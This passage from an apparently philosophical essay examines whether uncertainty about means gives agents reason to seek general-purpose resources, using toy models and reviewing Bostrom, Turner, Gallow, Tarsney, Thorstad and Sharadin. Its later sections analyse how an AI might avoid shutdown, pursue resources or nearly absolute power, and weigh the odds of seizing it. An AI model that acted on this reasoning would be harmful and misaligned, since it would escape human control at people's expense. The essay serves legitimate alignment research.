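Making releases cheaper has a surprisingly small effect. If each has a 0.2 chance of working and the cost per release falls from 0.02 to 0.002, the trust should fund 21 instead of 11. Another tenfold fall raises the number to 31.

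If the trust instead wanted as many colonies as possible, the twelfth release would add 0.2 of a colony on average, just like the first. But it would then want more money even if it knew exactly which islands were suitable, so its uncertainty would not be what made the extra money useful.

### When everything fails together

The calculation for the trust assumed that the releases were independent. Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the captive flock carries a virus that will stop the birds breeding anywhere. This would be a common-cause failure, where a single fact makes several candidate means fail together. If such a failure has probability $r$, no number of attempts can raise the chance of success above $1-r$, which here is 0.7.

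Each release still has a 0.2 chance of success overall if its chance is about 0.29 when the flock is healthy. But the trust's chance of a colony is now 0.57 after five releases and 0.68 after ten, down from 0.67 and 0.89. Only seven releases are now worth funding, instead of eleven.

The possibility of a virus also gives the trust a reason to give up. If donors pay for one release at a time and the releases are independent, the trust should keep trying however often it fails. But if the flock may be infected, each failure is evidence that it is. After eleven failures the trust should be about 95% sure of infection, and a twelfth release would have less than a 2% chance of success, so it would no longer be worth the cost.

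Money may still help if the trust spends it on the common cause of failure. Suppose a vet can find the virus and cure it. The treatment would be worth up to 0.28 to the trust, the cost of fourteen releases. The eighth release on its own is worth slightly less than the 0.02 it costs. So the trust has a reason to acquire money for the vet but not for more releases. However, it would first need to think of the virus, and agents often overlook what their plans have in common.

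General-purpose resources can also create a common cause of failure. Suppose the trust keeps all its money in one bank, which has a 0.05 chance of failing. If the bank fails, the trust can't fund any of the releases. A larger balance there would not reduce this risk, so the trust would do better to open an account at another bank.

### A little generality may be enough

An agent may also need less generality than it seems to. *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* (Jordan and Graves, 1991) examines how many different products a car plant should be able to build. Carmakers had to decide this one to three years before production began, and sales typically differed by about 40% from the forecasts made at that point.

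In one simulation, a firm had ten plants that could each build 100 cars a year. It sold ten models, and demand for each varied independently, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. The firm could set production after seeing demand, but only within the limits of what each plant could build.

| Arrangement | Pairings of plant and model | Expected sales |
|---|---|---|
| Each plant builds one model | 10 | 853 |
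| Each plant builds two models, in five separate groups | 20 | 896 |
| Each plant builds two models, in a single chain | 20 | 950 |
| Every plant builds every model | 100 | 954 |

In the chain, plant 2 builds models A and B, plant 3 builds B and C, plant 4 builds C and D, and so on around to plant 1, which builds J and A. If customers want more of A and less of D, plant 2 can build more of A and less of B. Plant 3 then makes up the missing B and builds less of C, and plant 4 makes up the missing C with the capacity freed by the lower demand for D. The spare capacity reaches A even though no plant builds both A and D. In the separate groups, A can gain capacity only from the one other model in its group.

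The chain therefore provides 96% of the benefit of full flexibility with 10 additional pairings instead of 90. Similarly, when Jordan and Graves used data based on real cars and assembly plants, six well-chosen pairings gave 94% of the benefit of adding all 110 possible pairings. The 1995 journal version of *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility* adds a test for finding weak points in an arrangement, in which the planner looks for the group of models most likely to run short while plants that build other models have capacity to spare.

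Flexibility can also substitute for extra capacity. In a smaller example, Jordan and Graves consider two plants with a capacity of 100 each and two models that may each sell 50, 100 or 150. Expected sales are 167 if each plant builds one model and 178 if each can build both. Adding 15 units of capacity to each plant would increase expected sales by about the same amount. So a firm that is unsure what will sell may do better to make its existing plants more adaptable than to acquire more capacity. If each plant could already build 150, it could meet any demand for its own model, and flexibility would not increase sales.

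Common causes limit the benefit here too. With ten plants, ten models and a standard deviation of 30, Jordan and Graves's formula gives a gain from a single chain of about 82 cars when demands are independent and about 31 when they have a correlation of 0.5. The gain would be zero if demands always rose and fell together, because a recession would leave every plant with spare capacity at the same time.

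Their results assume that the firm can list the ten models in advance. If customers want an eleventh that nobody foresaw, neither the chain nor plants that can build all ten will help, but cash might pay for new tooling. So an agent has a better reason to want something very general when it can't list its candidate means.

### When money cannot buy the answer

Cash is useful only if its owner knows what to buy. Wentworth (2020), in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, gives the example of Jeff Bezos, then officially the richest man in the world. Some way of spending a billion dollars would probably produce a cure for cancer within five years, but Bezos doesn't know what it is. Even if somebody knows, Bezos can't tell that person from the thousands who wrongly claim to.

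Wentworth combines this with a point about bottlenecks. A factory that makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen can make only a few grams if it has only a few grams of hydrogen, however many tons of nitrogen it adds. Similarly, someone who has plenty of money and no idea how to spend it gains little from more. Louis XV of France died of smallpox in 1774, despite his wealth and power. In the same year, a dairy farmer used cowpox to protect his family against the disease. Many people were offering the king protection, but he had no way to recognise the right one.

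A reader's comment on the essay separates two claims. The weak claim, that things money cannot buy may become the bottleneck, is hard to deny but applies only to some goals. The strong claim is that above a certain level of wealth, knowledge is the usual bottleneck or even the only one. Wentworth thinks that level is an income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, though his evidence is his own experience and that of people he knows. But someone who wants to build a bridge can hire engineers with a good record, and would run out of money long before running out of knowledge.

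A buyer can sometimes pay for tests instead of having to recognise an expert in advance. Suppose a rich patron has 1,000 proposed remedies for a disease, and exactly one works. A trial always passes the remedy that works, but also passes a useless one 5% of the time. After one round of trials, about 50 useless remedies remain, so a remedy that passed has only a 2% chance of being the right one. If the patron tests the survivors again, the chance rises to 29% for a remedy that has passed twice and 89% for one that has passed three times. The second and third rounds together add only about 55 trials to the first 1,000.

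This works only if passing one trial makes a useless remedy no more likely to pass the next. If patients tend to recover anyway, useless remedies will keep passing, and the patron needs somebody who understands why the trials are misleading. The trials must also produce results in time. A patron who wants a treatment for ageing may have to wait decades to learn whether one works.

An agent could also gather resources and wait to learn what to do. This is the option value argument again, and it works only if the knowledge arrives while it is still useful. The English doctor Edward Jenner published his evidence that cowpox protects against smallpox in 1798, 24 years after Louis XV died of smallpox.

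Wentworth concludes that people with enough money should invest in knowledge, particularly of subjects that apply to many problems, such as probability and microeconomics. Such knowledge is also a general-purpose resource, so he is arguing only against acquiring more money. Bostrom notes, however, that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. Bezos and Louis XV had plenty of advice but couldn't tell which of it was reliable.

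### Deadlines and thresholds

Acquiring resources takes time that an agent could spend on its goal. Suppose a climber is lost on a mountain and a rescue team can search 10% of the area each hour. If the team first spends two hours fetching volunteers, it can then search 15% an hour. With eight hours until dark, it will cover 90% of the area if it fetches the volunteers and 80% if it doesn't. With four hours, it will cover only 30% with them and 40% without. In both cases the team has no idea where the climber is, but it should fetch volunteers only if it has more than six hours.

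Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considers the drawbacks of pursuing useful means. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that long-term investments are less valuable compared with working directly on the problem when time horizons are short or goals take few resources to achieve.

Some means also require a minimum amount of money. Suppose a foundation has $4 million and four candidate vaccines for a cattle disease, of which exactly one works. Regulators will approve a vaccine only after a trial that costs $4 million. If the foundation hedges by spending $1 million on each candidate, all four trials will be too small to win approval. If it spends everything on one candidate, it has a 0.25 chance of success.

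Another $2 million would not improve this chance, because the foundation still couldn't afford a second trial. Another $4 million would raise it from 0.25 to 0.5. Suppose that raising each $2 million is as bad for the foundation as losing a 0.1 chance of success. The foundation should then raise the full $4 million, because the gain of 0.25 outweighs the loss of 0.2, but it should not raise only $2 million. So a threshold can make a small addition worthless even when a larger one is worthwhile.

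### Bold play

Holding something in reserve can lower an agent's chance of success even when it has time and knows its options. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied such cases in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. Suppose a gambler has 2 coins and needs 4 by morning to pay a debt, and anything less is useless to her. The only game she can play pays even money, and she wins each bet with probability 0.45.

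If she stakes both coins at once, she succeeds with probability 0.45. The cautious alternative is to stake one coin at a time and keep the rest. After two bets, she has won both with probability $0.45^2 = 0.2025$ and lost both with probability $0.55^2 = 0.3025$. Otherwise she has 2 coins again and starts over. Her chance of reaching 4 is therefore

$$\frac{0.2025}{0.2025+0.3025}\approx 0.40.$$

On average, she loses a tenth of whatever she stakes. She stakes 2 coins if she makes a single bet, but about 4 in total if she bets one coin at a time until she succeeds or goes broke, so she loses about twice as much on average.

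Dubins and Savage proved that bold play is the best strategy whenever the odds are against the gambler in a game of this kind. Bold play means staking everything she has at each turn, or just enough to reach her target if that is less. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* shows that staking as much as possible is not always best if the casino limits the size of bets. The odds matter even more than such limits. If the gambler won each bet with probability 0.55, betting one coin at a time would succeed with probability 0.60, compared with 0.55 for a single bold bet.

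A firm with a large debt due on Friday might be in a similar position. If it will close unless it pays in full, and all its remaining ventures lose money on average, spreading its cash among many small ventures may make closure more likely. Most agents are in a better position, because they can usually keep their money without losing any, and falling short of the target is seldom as bad as having nothing. The gambler would have no reason to bet boldly if 2 coins were half as good to her as 4.

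### When other agents respond

In all these cases, the rest of the world doesn't react to what the agent has. When other agents do react, having fewer options can be an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by binding himself.

A garrison holds an island with a bridge behind it. Its commander values keeping the island without a fight at 1, retreating over the bridge at 0.3, and staying to fight an attack at 0.2. The enemy will attack only if it expects her to retreat. With the bridge standing, she would retreat if attacked, so the enemy attacks and she gets 0.3. If she burns the bridge and the enemy sees her do it, she would have to fight if attacked, so the enemy does not attack and she gets 1.

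She could be wrong about the enemy. If it attacks anyway, she gets 0.2, which is less than she would have gotten with the bridge. Burning the bridge is still the better choice if it has more than a one in eight chance of stopping the attack. The result that extra options can't hurt doesn't apply here, because the enemy's choice depends on whether the bridge is there.

Money can have the same drawback as the bridge. Suppose only one firm rents out drilling rigs, and it looks at a town's treasury before it sets its fee. A town with twice as much money may pay twice as much for the same rig. A town that has already spent the extra money on a school has a better argument for a low price.

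Bostrom allows for agents that restrict themselves. He suggests that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others check that it has done so, because they may otherwise refuse to deal with it. He also lists reasons why a superintelligence with no significant rivals might not develop a technology. For example, it might have made a binding commitment not to, or fear that the technology would make its own system less stable. A world government might avoid developing tools that would help rebels, even if the tools had some good uses.

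Trying to acquire resources can also provoke opposition that lowers the chance of success, even when the resources would be useful. Suppose a railway company doesn't know which of three valleys will get planning permission for its line. If it buys land in the likeliest valley, it has a 0.6 chance of building the railway. If it buys land in all three, its chance rises to 0.8 if the other landowners don't notice, but falls to 0.1 if they notice and join forces against it. The company should buy land in all three valleys only if the chance of such opposition is below about 0.29.

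The company could try to buy the land in secret. A more powerful agent might not need to care what others think. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI system that wants paperclips and can invest in better ways of taking resources from others. If it becomes powerful enough, it can take everything weaker agents have. In this model, the catastrophe happens because the system invests enough to become the most powerful agent, not because it spends everything on paperclips. But it starts with no special ability to take resources and has to learn how, just as it learns how to make paperclips. Others may notice what it is doing before it is strong enough to ignore them.

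An agent with rivals can't always stay safe by acquiring little. Hobbes's man arms himself because his neighbours may rob him whether or not he threatens them. Bostrom leaves open how these considerations balance out. He says that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to invest in more resources, and that an agent that starts late may find nothing left to take. He thinks the strategic questions for an agent unsure whether it has powerful rivals are complicated "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

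### Can an agent ever be certain enough?

Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal may not stop acquiring resources once it has enough to achieve it. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. Each check is worth much less than the one before, but the agent can never be wholly certain that it has succeeded, so another check always has some value.

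*Superintelligence 12* summarises a version of this argument from Bostrom's 2014 book, in which an agent's goal is ten paperclips. The agent always values trying to become more certain that there are ten over doing nothing. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* discusses another version with a million paperclips. If the goal is exactly a million, the agent spends its resources on more and more computing power to judge whether it has met the goal.

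Some doubt always remains, but the strength of the agent's reason to acquire more resources depends on how much it can gain by reducing that doubt. Suppose the agent with 32 paperclips thinks there is a 1% chance that it has made a mistake. If it has, each check has an independent 0.9 chance of finding the mistake, which the agent can then correct. The first check adds 0.009 to the chance of success, the second adds 0.0009 and the third adds 0.00009. All the checks it could ever make add no more than 0.01 in total.

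If the loss from each check is a thousandth of the goal's value, the agent should make one check and stop. If the loss is a trillionth, it should make ten. The agent will eventually stop if the loss is fixed at any amount above zero, but it has no reason to stop if the loss is zero.

Ten checks might still use a lot of resources, because later ones could be much harder. If each needed ten times as much computing power as the one before, the tenth would need a billion times as much as the first. The agent would go ahead if what it gave up to get that computing power was worth less than about a hundred-billionth of what the goal was worth.

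Bostrom says the agent could pursue unlimited resources "if there were no relevant cost to the agent", and that it would keep testing as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. The agent doesn't care about money, electricity or human lives for their own sake, so if it turned a city into computers, the damage would count as a cost only if it made the 32 paperclips less likely to exist or to meet the specification.

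Even a very small risk to the paperclips would outweigh the benefit of another check. After five checks, the agent's remaining doubt is about one in ten million, and a sixth check would remove nine-tenths of that. If acquiring the resources for the sixth check had even a one in a million chance of leading people to destroy the paperclips, the agent should not acquire them. It would also have to consider the risk of breaking a paperclip while testing it. A second goal would give the agent another reason to stop, since it could use the same resources for that goal instead. If it also wanted to prove theorems, the time needed to count the paperclips again could easily be better spent on proofs.

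An agent cannot remove some doubts by repeating its checks. If it suspects that its memory or sensors are faulty, all the checks that rely on them may be wrong for the same reason. More resources would help only if they let the agent run a different kind of check.

Bostrom argues that a civilisation may eventually need to spend very little to acquire more resources. Once it can build self-reproducing space probes, it could launch a single successful probe and gradually colonise much of the observable universe, assuming that nobody lives there. Because it would spend less and less on each additional unit of resources, he thinks expansion could continue indefinitely even with steeply declining returns.

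Even if each check costs less than the last, the agent should continue only while the cost stays below the benefit, which is also falling. Suppose the first check costs 0.001, and with each later check the cost halves while the benefit still falls by nine-tenths. The second check is worth 0.0009 and costs 0.0005, so the agent should make it. The third is worth 0.00009 and costs 0.00025, so the agent should stop after the second. Bostrom also points out that discounting the future gives an agent no special reason to stop, because it reduces the later costs as much as the later benefits. That is right, but the benefit of another check also falls because the agent has less doubt left to remove, and this doesn't reduce the cost.

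The single probe is a better example for his argument. If the agent launches only once and the probes then spread by themselves, it can compare the downsides of that launch with everything the later resources might do for its goal, without justifying each new planet separately. An agent with a doubt of one in ten million should launch the probe if the downsides are smaller than that by its own standards, including any risk that the launch provokes somebody or that the probes come back and cause trouble.

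Bostrom's argument is also stronger if the goal extends into the future. An agent that wants 32 paperclips to exist forever must guard against fires, earthquakes and thieves as well as counting mistakes. Bostrom notes that it could use extra resources to build stronger defences. The remaining risk from these dangers may be far greater than the risk of a miscount after ten checks, and new dangers can keep appearing. The agent might then have a reason to acquire much more, even if doing so somewhat hindered its goal. An agent that only had to deliver 32 paperclips by noon could do nothing after noon to improve its chances, so any remaining doubt would give it no reason to acquire anything.

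## Does the argument show that agents with most goals will seek resources?

People who study AI are interested in the claim that agents with most goals will seek resources. If this is true, an observer can predict this behaviour without knowing what an agent wants. The claim would cover both an agent that wants its paperclips to last forever and one that only has to deliver them by noon, although the first has more use for resources. Uncertainty about means could support the claim, but the original arguments for it relied mainly on other grounds.

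### How Omohundro and Bostrom argue

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expected AI systems to behave roughly like the rational agents of economic theory. He concluded that they would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises his case for acquiring resources: nothing can act without matter and energy, so a system that controls more of them can do more to achieve its goals.

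An agent that is certain which means will work can still have a reason to seek resources, because they can let it achieve more of its goal. A builder who knows exactly how to lay a road can lay more of it with more stone. Bostrom's argument from mature technology also applies to agents without this uncertainty. In one of his examples, a superintelligence that wants to calculate the digits of π knows how to do so, but wants more hardware to calculate more of them.

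Uncertainty about means could extend the argument from goals with no natural stopping point to goals that need very little. Suppose a collector wants one particular stamp. If he knows which dealer has it, he needs the price of the stamp and one bus fare. If any of twenty dealers in twenty towns might have it, he may need twenty bus fares. His uncertainty gives him a reason to want more money, but only nineteen fares more than if he knew the dealer.

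### When only the observer is uncertain

Researchers have tried to prove that agents with most goals will seek power, which they usually define as the ability to bring about a wide range of results. In the main proofs, the observer is the one who is uncertain about the agent's goals.

In *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, Turner and colleagues (2021) describe an agent's surroundings as a map of states. In the simplified version that Thorstad presents, each action leads to a known next state. Each state has a reward, and rewards count for less the later they come. The agent knows the map and the rewards and takes the best route.

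Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door opens onto a landing that leads to one room, and the right door opens onto a landing that leads to three. The agent can't go back through a door, but it can stay in any room for as long as it likes. One of the four rooms gives a reward of 1 in every period, and everywhere else gives 0. The agent should go right for three of the four possible locations of the reward.

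Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach in any other way, and one region contains a copy of the other. For any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

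They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\left[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in the state now, $V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward from following the best route from there, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on each period's reward relative to the one before. $E$ is the average over the rewards the observer thinks possible. The fraction in front turns the total into an amount per period. If the observer thinks the reward is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms, the right landing has a power of 0.75 and the left landing has a power of 0.25.

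The figure of 0.75 is the observer's probability that the reward is somewhere the agent can reach from the right landing. It is not the agent's chance of success, since the agent always finds the reward. If the reward is in the room on the left, the agent goes left.

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that the result about options doesn't establish this, because an agent with many options could use them to help people or save whales.

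He also imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. If Dreamland were large enough, the theorem would imply that most arrangements of rewards favour entering it and never leaving. One possible reply is that an intelligent agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly, but this would make the number of states a poor guide to what the agent will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown. Rosenhead's robustness score had the same weakness, since a planner could change it by listing several versions of one health system.

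### Take or wait

Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and an observer who knows nothing about what she wants. The observer treats how much Sia desires each possible world as an independent random draw. The average is the same for every world, and each draw is as likely to fall above it as below it by any given amount.

In one of his cases, Sia is offered one prize a day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are five prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite. She takes the first only if it is her favourite, so she waits on the first day with probability 0.8.

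Gallow concludes that agents with random desires are biased towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds this bias both in agents that choose afresh each day and in agents that fix a plan at the start and stick to it. Suppose an agent can take one prize today or wait and choose among several others. If it chooses afresh each day, it compares today's prize with the best of the others. If it fixes a plan at the start, it picks from a list of plans, most of which begin with waiting.

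A bias towards more choices is not a bias towards resources, or even towards survival. Suppose Sia can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again whenever she survives. Because playing leads to more choices, Gallow finds that, other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play than to end the game, even though playing might kill her.

Gallow proves that Sia, whose desires are random, is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts when no later decisions follow. For example, she is as likely to prefer leaving a pile of gold as collecting it. But gold is useful mainly for later decisions, so considering a single decision leaves out most of its value. Gallow's sequences of decisions give Sia more choices, but they include no resource like gold that could improve her chances in many of those choices. Tarsney describes Gallow's case as mainly negative,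 because Gallow finds a lack of support for the claim that agents will seek power without showing that they won't.

Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, which matters for an agent that doesn't know what its means will achieve. Suppose Sia can choose among three acts. She knows what two of them will lead to, but the third is equally likely to lead to either of two other results. If how much she values each of the four results is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, she chooses the uncertain act with probability 0.30 and each of the others with probability 0.35. She is less likely to choose the uncertain act because its value is the average of two draws, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single draw.

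Gallow suggests that Sia has less reason to improve her own mind or technology because the results are hard to foresee. Money differs in that an agent can decide what to buy with it later, when it may know more.

### A known desire and a hidden prize

We can change Gallow's game so that the agent is the one who is uncertain. Everyone knows that the agent wants a ring. The ring is equally likely to be in any of five closed boxes. Today the agent can take the first box, which ends the game, or give it up and choose one of the other four tomorrow. Tonight a messenger will tell the agent where the ring is.

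Taking the first box gives the agent a 0.2 chance of getting the ring. Waiting gives it a 0.8 chance, because it will get the ring unless the ring was in the first box. In Gallow's game, 80% of agents wait, and all of them get the prize they want, whereas here every agent waits and 80% of them get the ring.

If the messenger never comes, waiting is no better than taking the first box. There is a 0.8 chance that the ring is still there, and the agent then has a one in four chance of picking the right box, so its overall chance of getting the ring is 0.2, the same as for taking the first box.

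If the messenger comes with probability $q$, and the agent can still get the box it chooses with probability $c$, waiting is worth $c(0.2+0.6q)$. This is better than taking the first box when

$$c>\frac{1}{1+3q}.$$

If the messenger has an even chance of coming, $c$ must be above 0.4. So Gallow's preference for keeping choices open applies here only if the agent will probably learn something and be able to use it. Sia doesn't need a messenger because she already knows which prize she likes best and when it will come.

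Uncertainty about means can also make agents with different goals behave more alike. Suppose one agent wants a ring, another a letter and a third a packet of seeds. Each thing is equally likely to be in any of the five boxes, and the messenger knows where everything is, so all three should wait. If they already knew where their things were, each would have a one in five chance of taking the first box. An observer who doesn't know what any of them wants can therefore predict their behaviour better when they are uncertain.

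Suppose we add a resource to the example, so that an agent that gives up the first box gets a coin, which it needs to open any of the other four. The probabilities don't change, and all three agents should take the coin. But they agree only because everything they want is in boxes that the same coin can open, and an agent that wants to go for a walk would have no use for the coin.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

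In Tarsney's model, a lottery is a list of final outcomes with a probability for each. An agent in a given position can choose from a set of lotteries, one for each strategy it could follow from there, and it has more power if the set is larger. Uncertainty about which means will work affects which lotteries the agent can choose. For example, a council that can't tell where the water is has no strategy that is certain to produce a well.

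Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random. He assumes that swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change how likely a function is, that he can't rule out any region of possible functions, and that the agent almost certainly cares which outcome happens.

His first proposition compares two positions, one of which offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. A random agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. The extra lotteries can't make its best option worse, and for some utility functions they make it better. Other agents gain nothing from them, so they are indifferent and may choose either position.

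His second proposition is stronger. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, then whatever the agent wants, it can improve on any lottery in the smaller set. A random agent therefore chooses the larger set with probability 1.

For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, an agent can give any one of them a probability of 0.5, and the other two get 0.25 each. In a strong position, it can give any one of them 0.6, and the other two get 0.2 each. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.4 and 0 has an expected value of 0.6 in the weak position and 0.68 in the strong one. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes gains from the strong position, because it can move probability from the other two outcomes to its favourite.

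Tarsney suggests, with the concession about idealisation quoted earlier, that money, energy or computing power might improve an agent's position in this way. The proposition shows what follows if a resource helps with every goal, but not whether any resource does.

Gallow thinks results of this sort are too easy to be interesting. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, it is of course useful, but free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Tarsney replies that his results also show that agents may give something up or take a risk to get into a stronger position. In the example with three outcomes, the agent should move from the weak position to the strong one even if the attempt has up to about a 12% chance of leaving it with its worst outcome.

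### Options that power does not rank

Real options seldom fit either proposition. Suppose the town has good evidence for the eastern site, as in the second case of the well model. The fixed rig then gives it a 0.7 chance of a well, compared with 0.564 for cash. But the council could instead spend the cash on a school, which it would be certain to get and which the rig can't provide. Each option therefore offers a lottery that the other doesn't, so neither set of lotteries contains the other.

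Tarsney also considers a looser comparison that ignores which outcome is which. If we swap the labels "well" and "school", everything the council can do with the rig, including leaving it unused, has a counterpart in what it can do with cash. He proves that in such cases a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, which here is cash, as the smaller one. But an observer who knows that this council wants water should expect it to buy the rig.

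No definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves this with an example that works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. With four outcomes, the agent chooses between two positions:

- In the first, it can rule out one outcome, and the other three are equally likely.
- In the second, it can give one outcome a probability of 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

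An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain to be happy, to the second, where its chance is 5/6. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. To predict which position a random agent is likely to choose, we have to know which kind of agent is more common.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no agent could do better in any other position. Absolute power is probably impossible, but he argues that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

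Suppose an agent expects to get 0.3 of what it could want if it carries on as it is, 0.99 if it gains nearly absolute power, and 0 if it tries to gain that power and fails. It should try if its chance of success is more than about 30%. If it expected 0.95 without trying, it would need about a 96% chance. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence arguments will tell us more about agents that have a good chance of gaining such power than about agents in a world where many others are strong and seeking power is dangerous.

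Nearly absolute power would also remove most of an agent's uncertainty about means, since it could bring about almost anything it wanted. But the agent would still have to find out how to get that power, and its first attempt might fail.

### From useful to have to worth pursuing

Gallow distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's definition of convergence conflates, that resources would be useful to an agent if it had them and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him, but he isn't at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines that Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

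Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at much lower cost than a person could. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer is only partly convincing. If one agent can earn a million dollars in an afternoon and another needs ten years, the first gives up less time, whatever it would otherwise have done, though an afternoon may still be too long if it is delivering milk.

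Uncertainty about means doesn't close the gap between useful and worth pursuing, because it doesn't make resources any cheaper to get.

Thorstad adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks the argument that AI threatens humanity's existence needs the even stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue something like power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone tries to control the world.

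Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with whatever any of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Gaining power is more likely to mean taking it from others when agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

Thorstad considers the reply that AI systems will have badly wrong goals, either because designers reward the wrong thing or because a goal learned in training leads to different behaviour outside training. He accepts that both happen to some degree, but argues that the known examples fall far short of what the argument requires and that many involve very simple systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused.

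A model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent carrying out a long task. Thorstad's better point is that if the danger comes from the particular goals that training produces, as this reply concedes, an argument about most possible goals can't establish it. He compares this with a man who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the values the man gives to those two acts would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, counting the possible goals that favour taking resources doesn't show how likely training is to produce one of them.

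Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. But he points out that the probability of power-seeking doesn't have to be high to matter, since an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power "would be more than enough to worry about".

### More resources than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. It might mean that the action makes success more likely than doing nothing would. But suppose a job applicant is certain to get the job if he does nothing and certain to lose it if he does anything else. On this definition, doing nothing doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees success.

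Sharadin prefers to say that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. In the second case of the well model, holding cash promotes the town's goal compared with doing nothing, because it raises the chance of a well from 0 to 0.564, but not compared with buying the fixed rig, which gives a chance of 0.7. If someone says that cash is useful for getting water, we can't tell which comparison they have in mind.

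Sharadin makes the same point about very large amounts of resources. Acquiring them rather than nothing would promote almost any goal, but that isn't alarming, because agents rarely face only those two choices. It would be alarming if acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources promoted almost any goal, but he thinks it doesn't. For example, a person who wants a stick of gum from the corner store is just as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million, and a person who wants to be middle class is better off without the million.

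He also considers another account, in which an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like what the agent wants. This doesn't help the argument either, because a millionaire who wants to buy gum is no closer to having bought it after receiving another dollar.

Uncertainty about means weakens the gum example a little. Suppose the corner store is closed one day in ten, and the next store is a $20 taxi ride away. With $1, the buyer has a 0.9 chance of getting gum today, and with $21 she might have a 0.99 chance. A million dollars could add at most another 0.01, perhaps by letting her pay a shopkeeper to open at night. If it adds anything, acquiring a million rather than $21 could promote her goal even on Sharadin's definition, provided getting the money doesn't use up the day. But this reason is very weak, and Sharadin deliberately leaves aside how strong such reasons are.

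Open-ended goals, like calculating digits of π, are a harder case for his view. He grants that an agent with such a goal could generally do more with extreme resources than with moderate ones. But he denies that it should generally seek extreme resources, because trying to get them is more difficult and may fail in worse ways.

Suppose an agent can calculate 100 digits with moderate resources and 1,000 with extreme ones, but would be left with nothing if it tried to get extreme resources and failed. If it wants to calculate as many digits as possible on average, it should try only if its chance of success is above 10%. Sharadin is right that the usefulness of extreme resources isn't enough to show that the agent should seek them, but a very capable agent may have a much better than 10% chance of getting them.

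### Do different goals share enough means?

Even if every agent that is uncertain about means has a reason to acquire a general-purpose resource, it doesn't follow that they all have a reason to acquire the same one. The doctor with an unknown infection to treat wants an antibiotic that works against many bacteria, the farmer with spotted tomatoes wants pickers, and the town wants a rig it can move. Each resource is general-purpose given the means one agent is considering, but useless to the other two.

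Money could serve all three agents because they can trade it for antibiotics, labour and rigs, and this would be true even if each knew exactly what to buy. Uncertainty about which means will work gives them an additional reason to keep money instead of spending it at once.

How many agents this affects depends on how easily they can turn money into what they need. Suppose many towns have different projects, each with several candidate means. As in the well model, $p$ is the chance that the most promising means works, and news of which means will work arrives in time with probability 0.8. The towns otherwise differ only in their conversion rates, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A town without a budget can raise one, but doing so is as bad as losing a 0.6 chance of success.

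| $p$ | Towns with a budget that should hold cash | Towns without a budget that should raise one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 71% | 29% |

When the towns are less sure what will work, more of them should hold cash instead of buying a specific means, but fewer should raise money at all. With $p$ at 0.7, any town can raise the money, buy the likeliest means and have a 0.7 chance of success, which is enough to justify raising it. With $p$ at 0.25, raising it is justified only for towns with a conversion rate above about 0.71. If raising the money were only as bad as losing a 0.2 chance of success, every town should raise it at either value of $p$.

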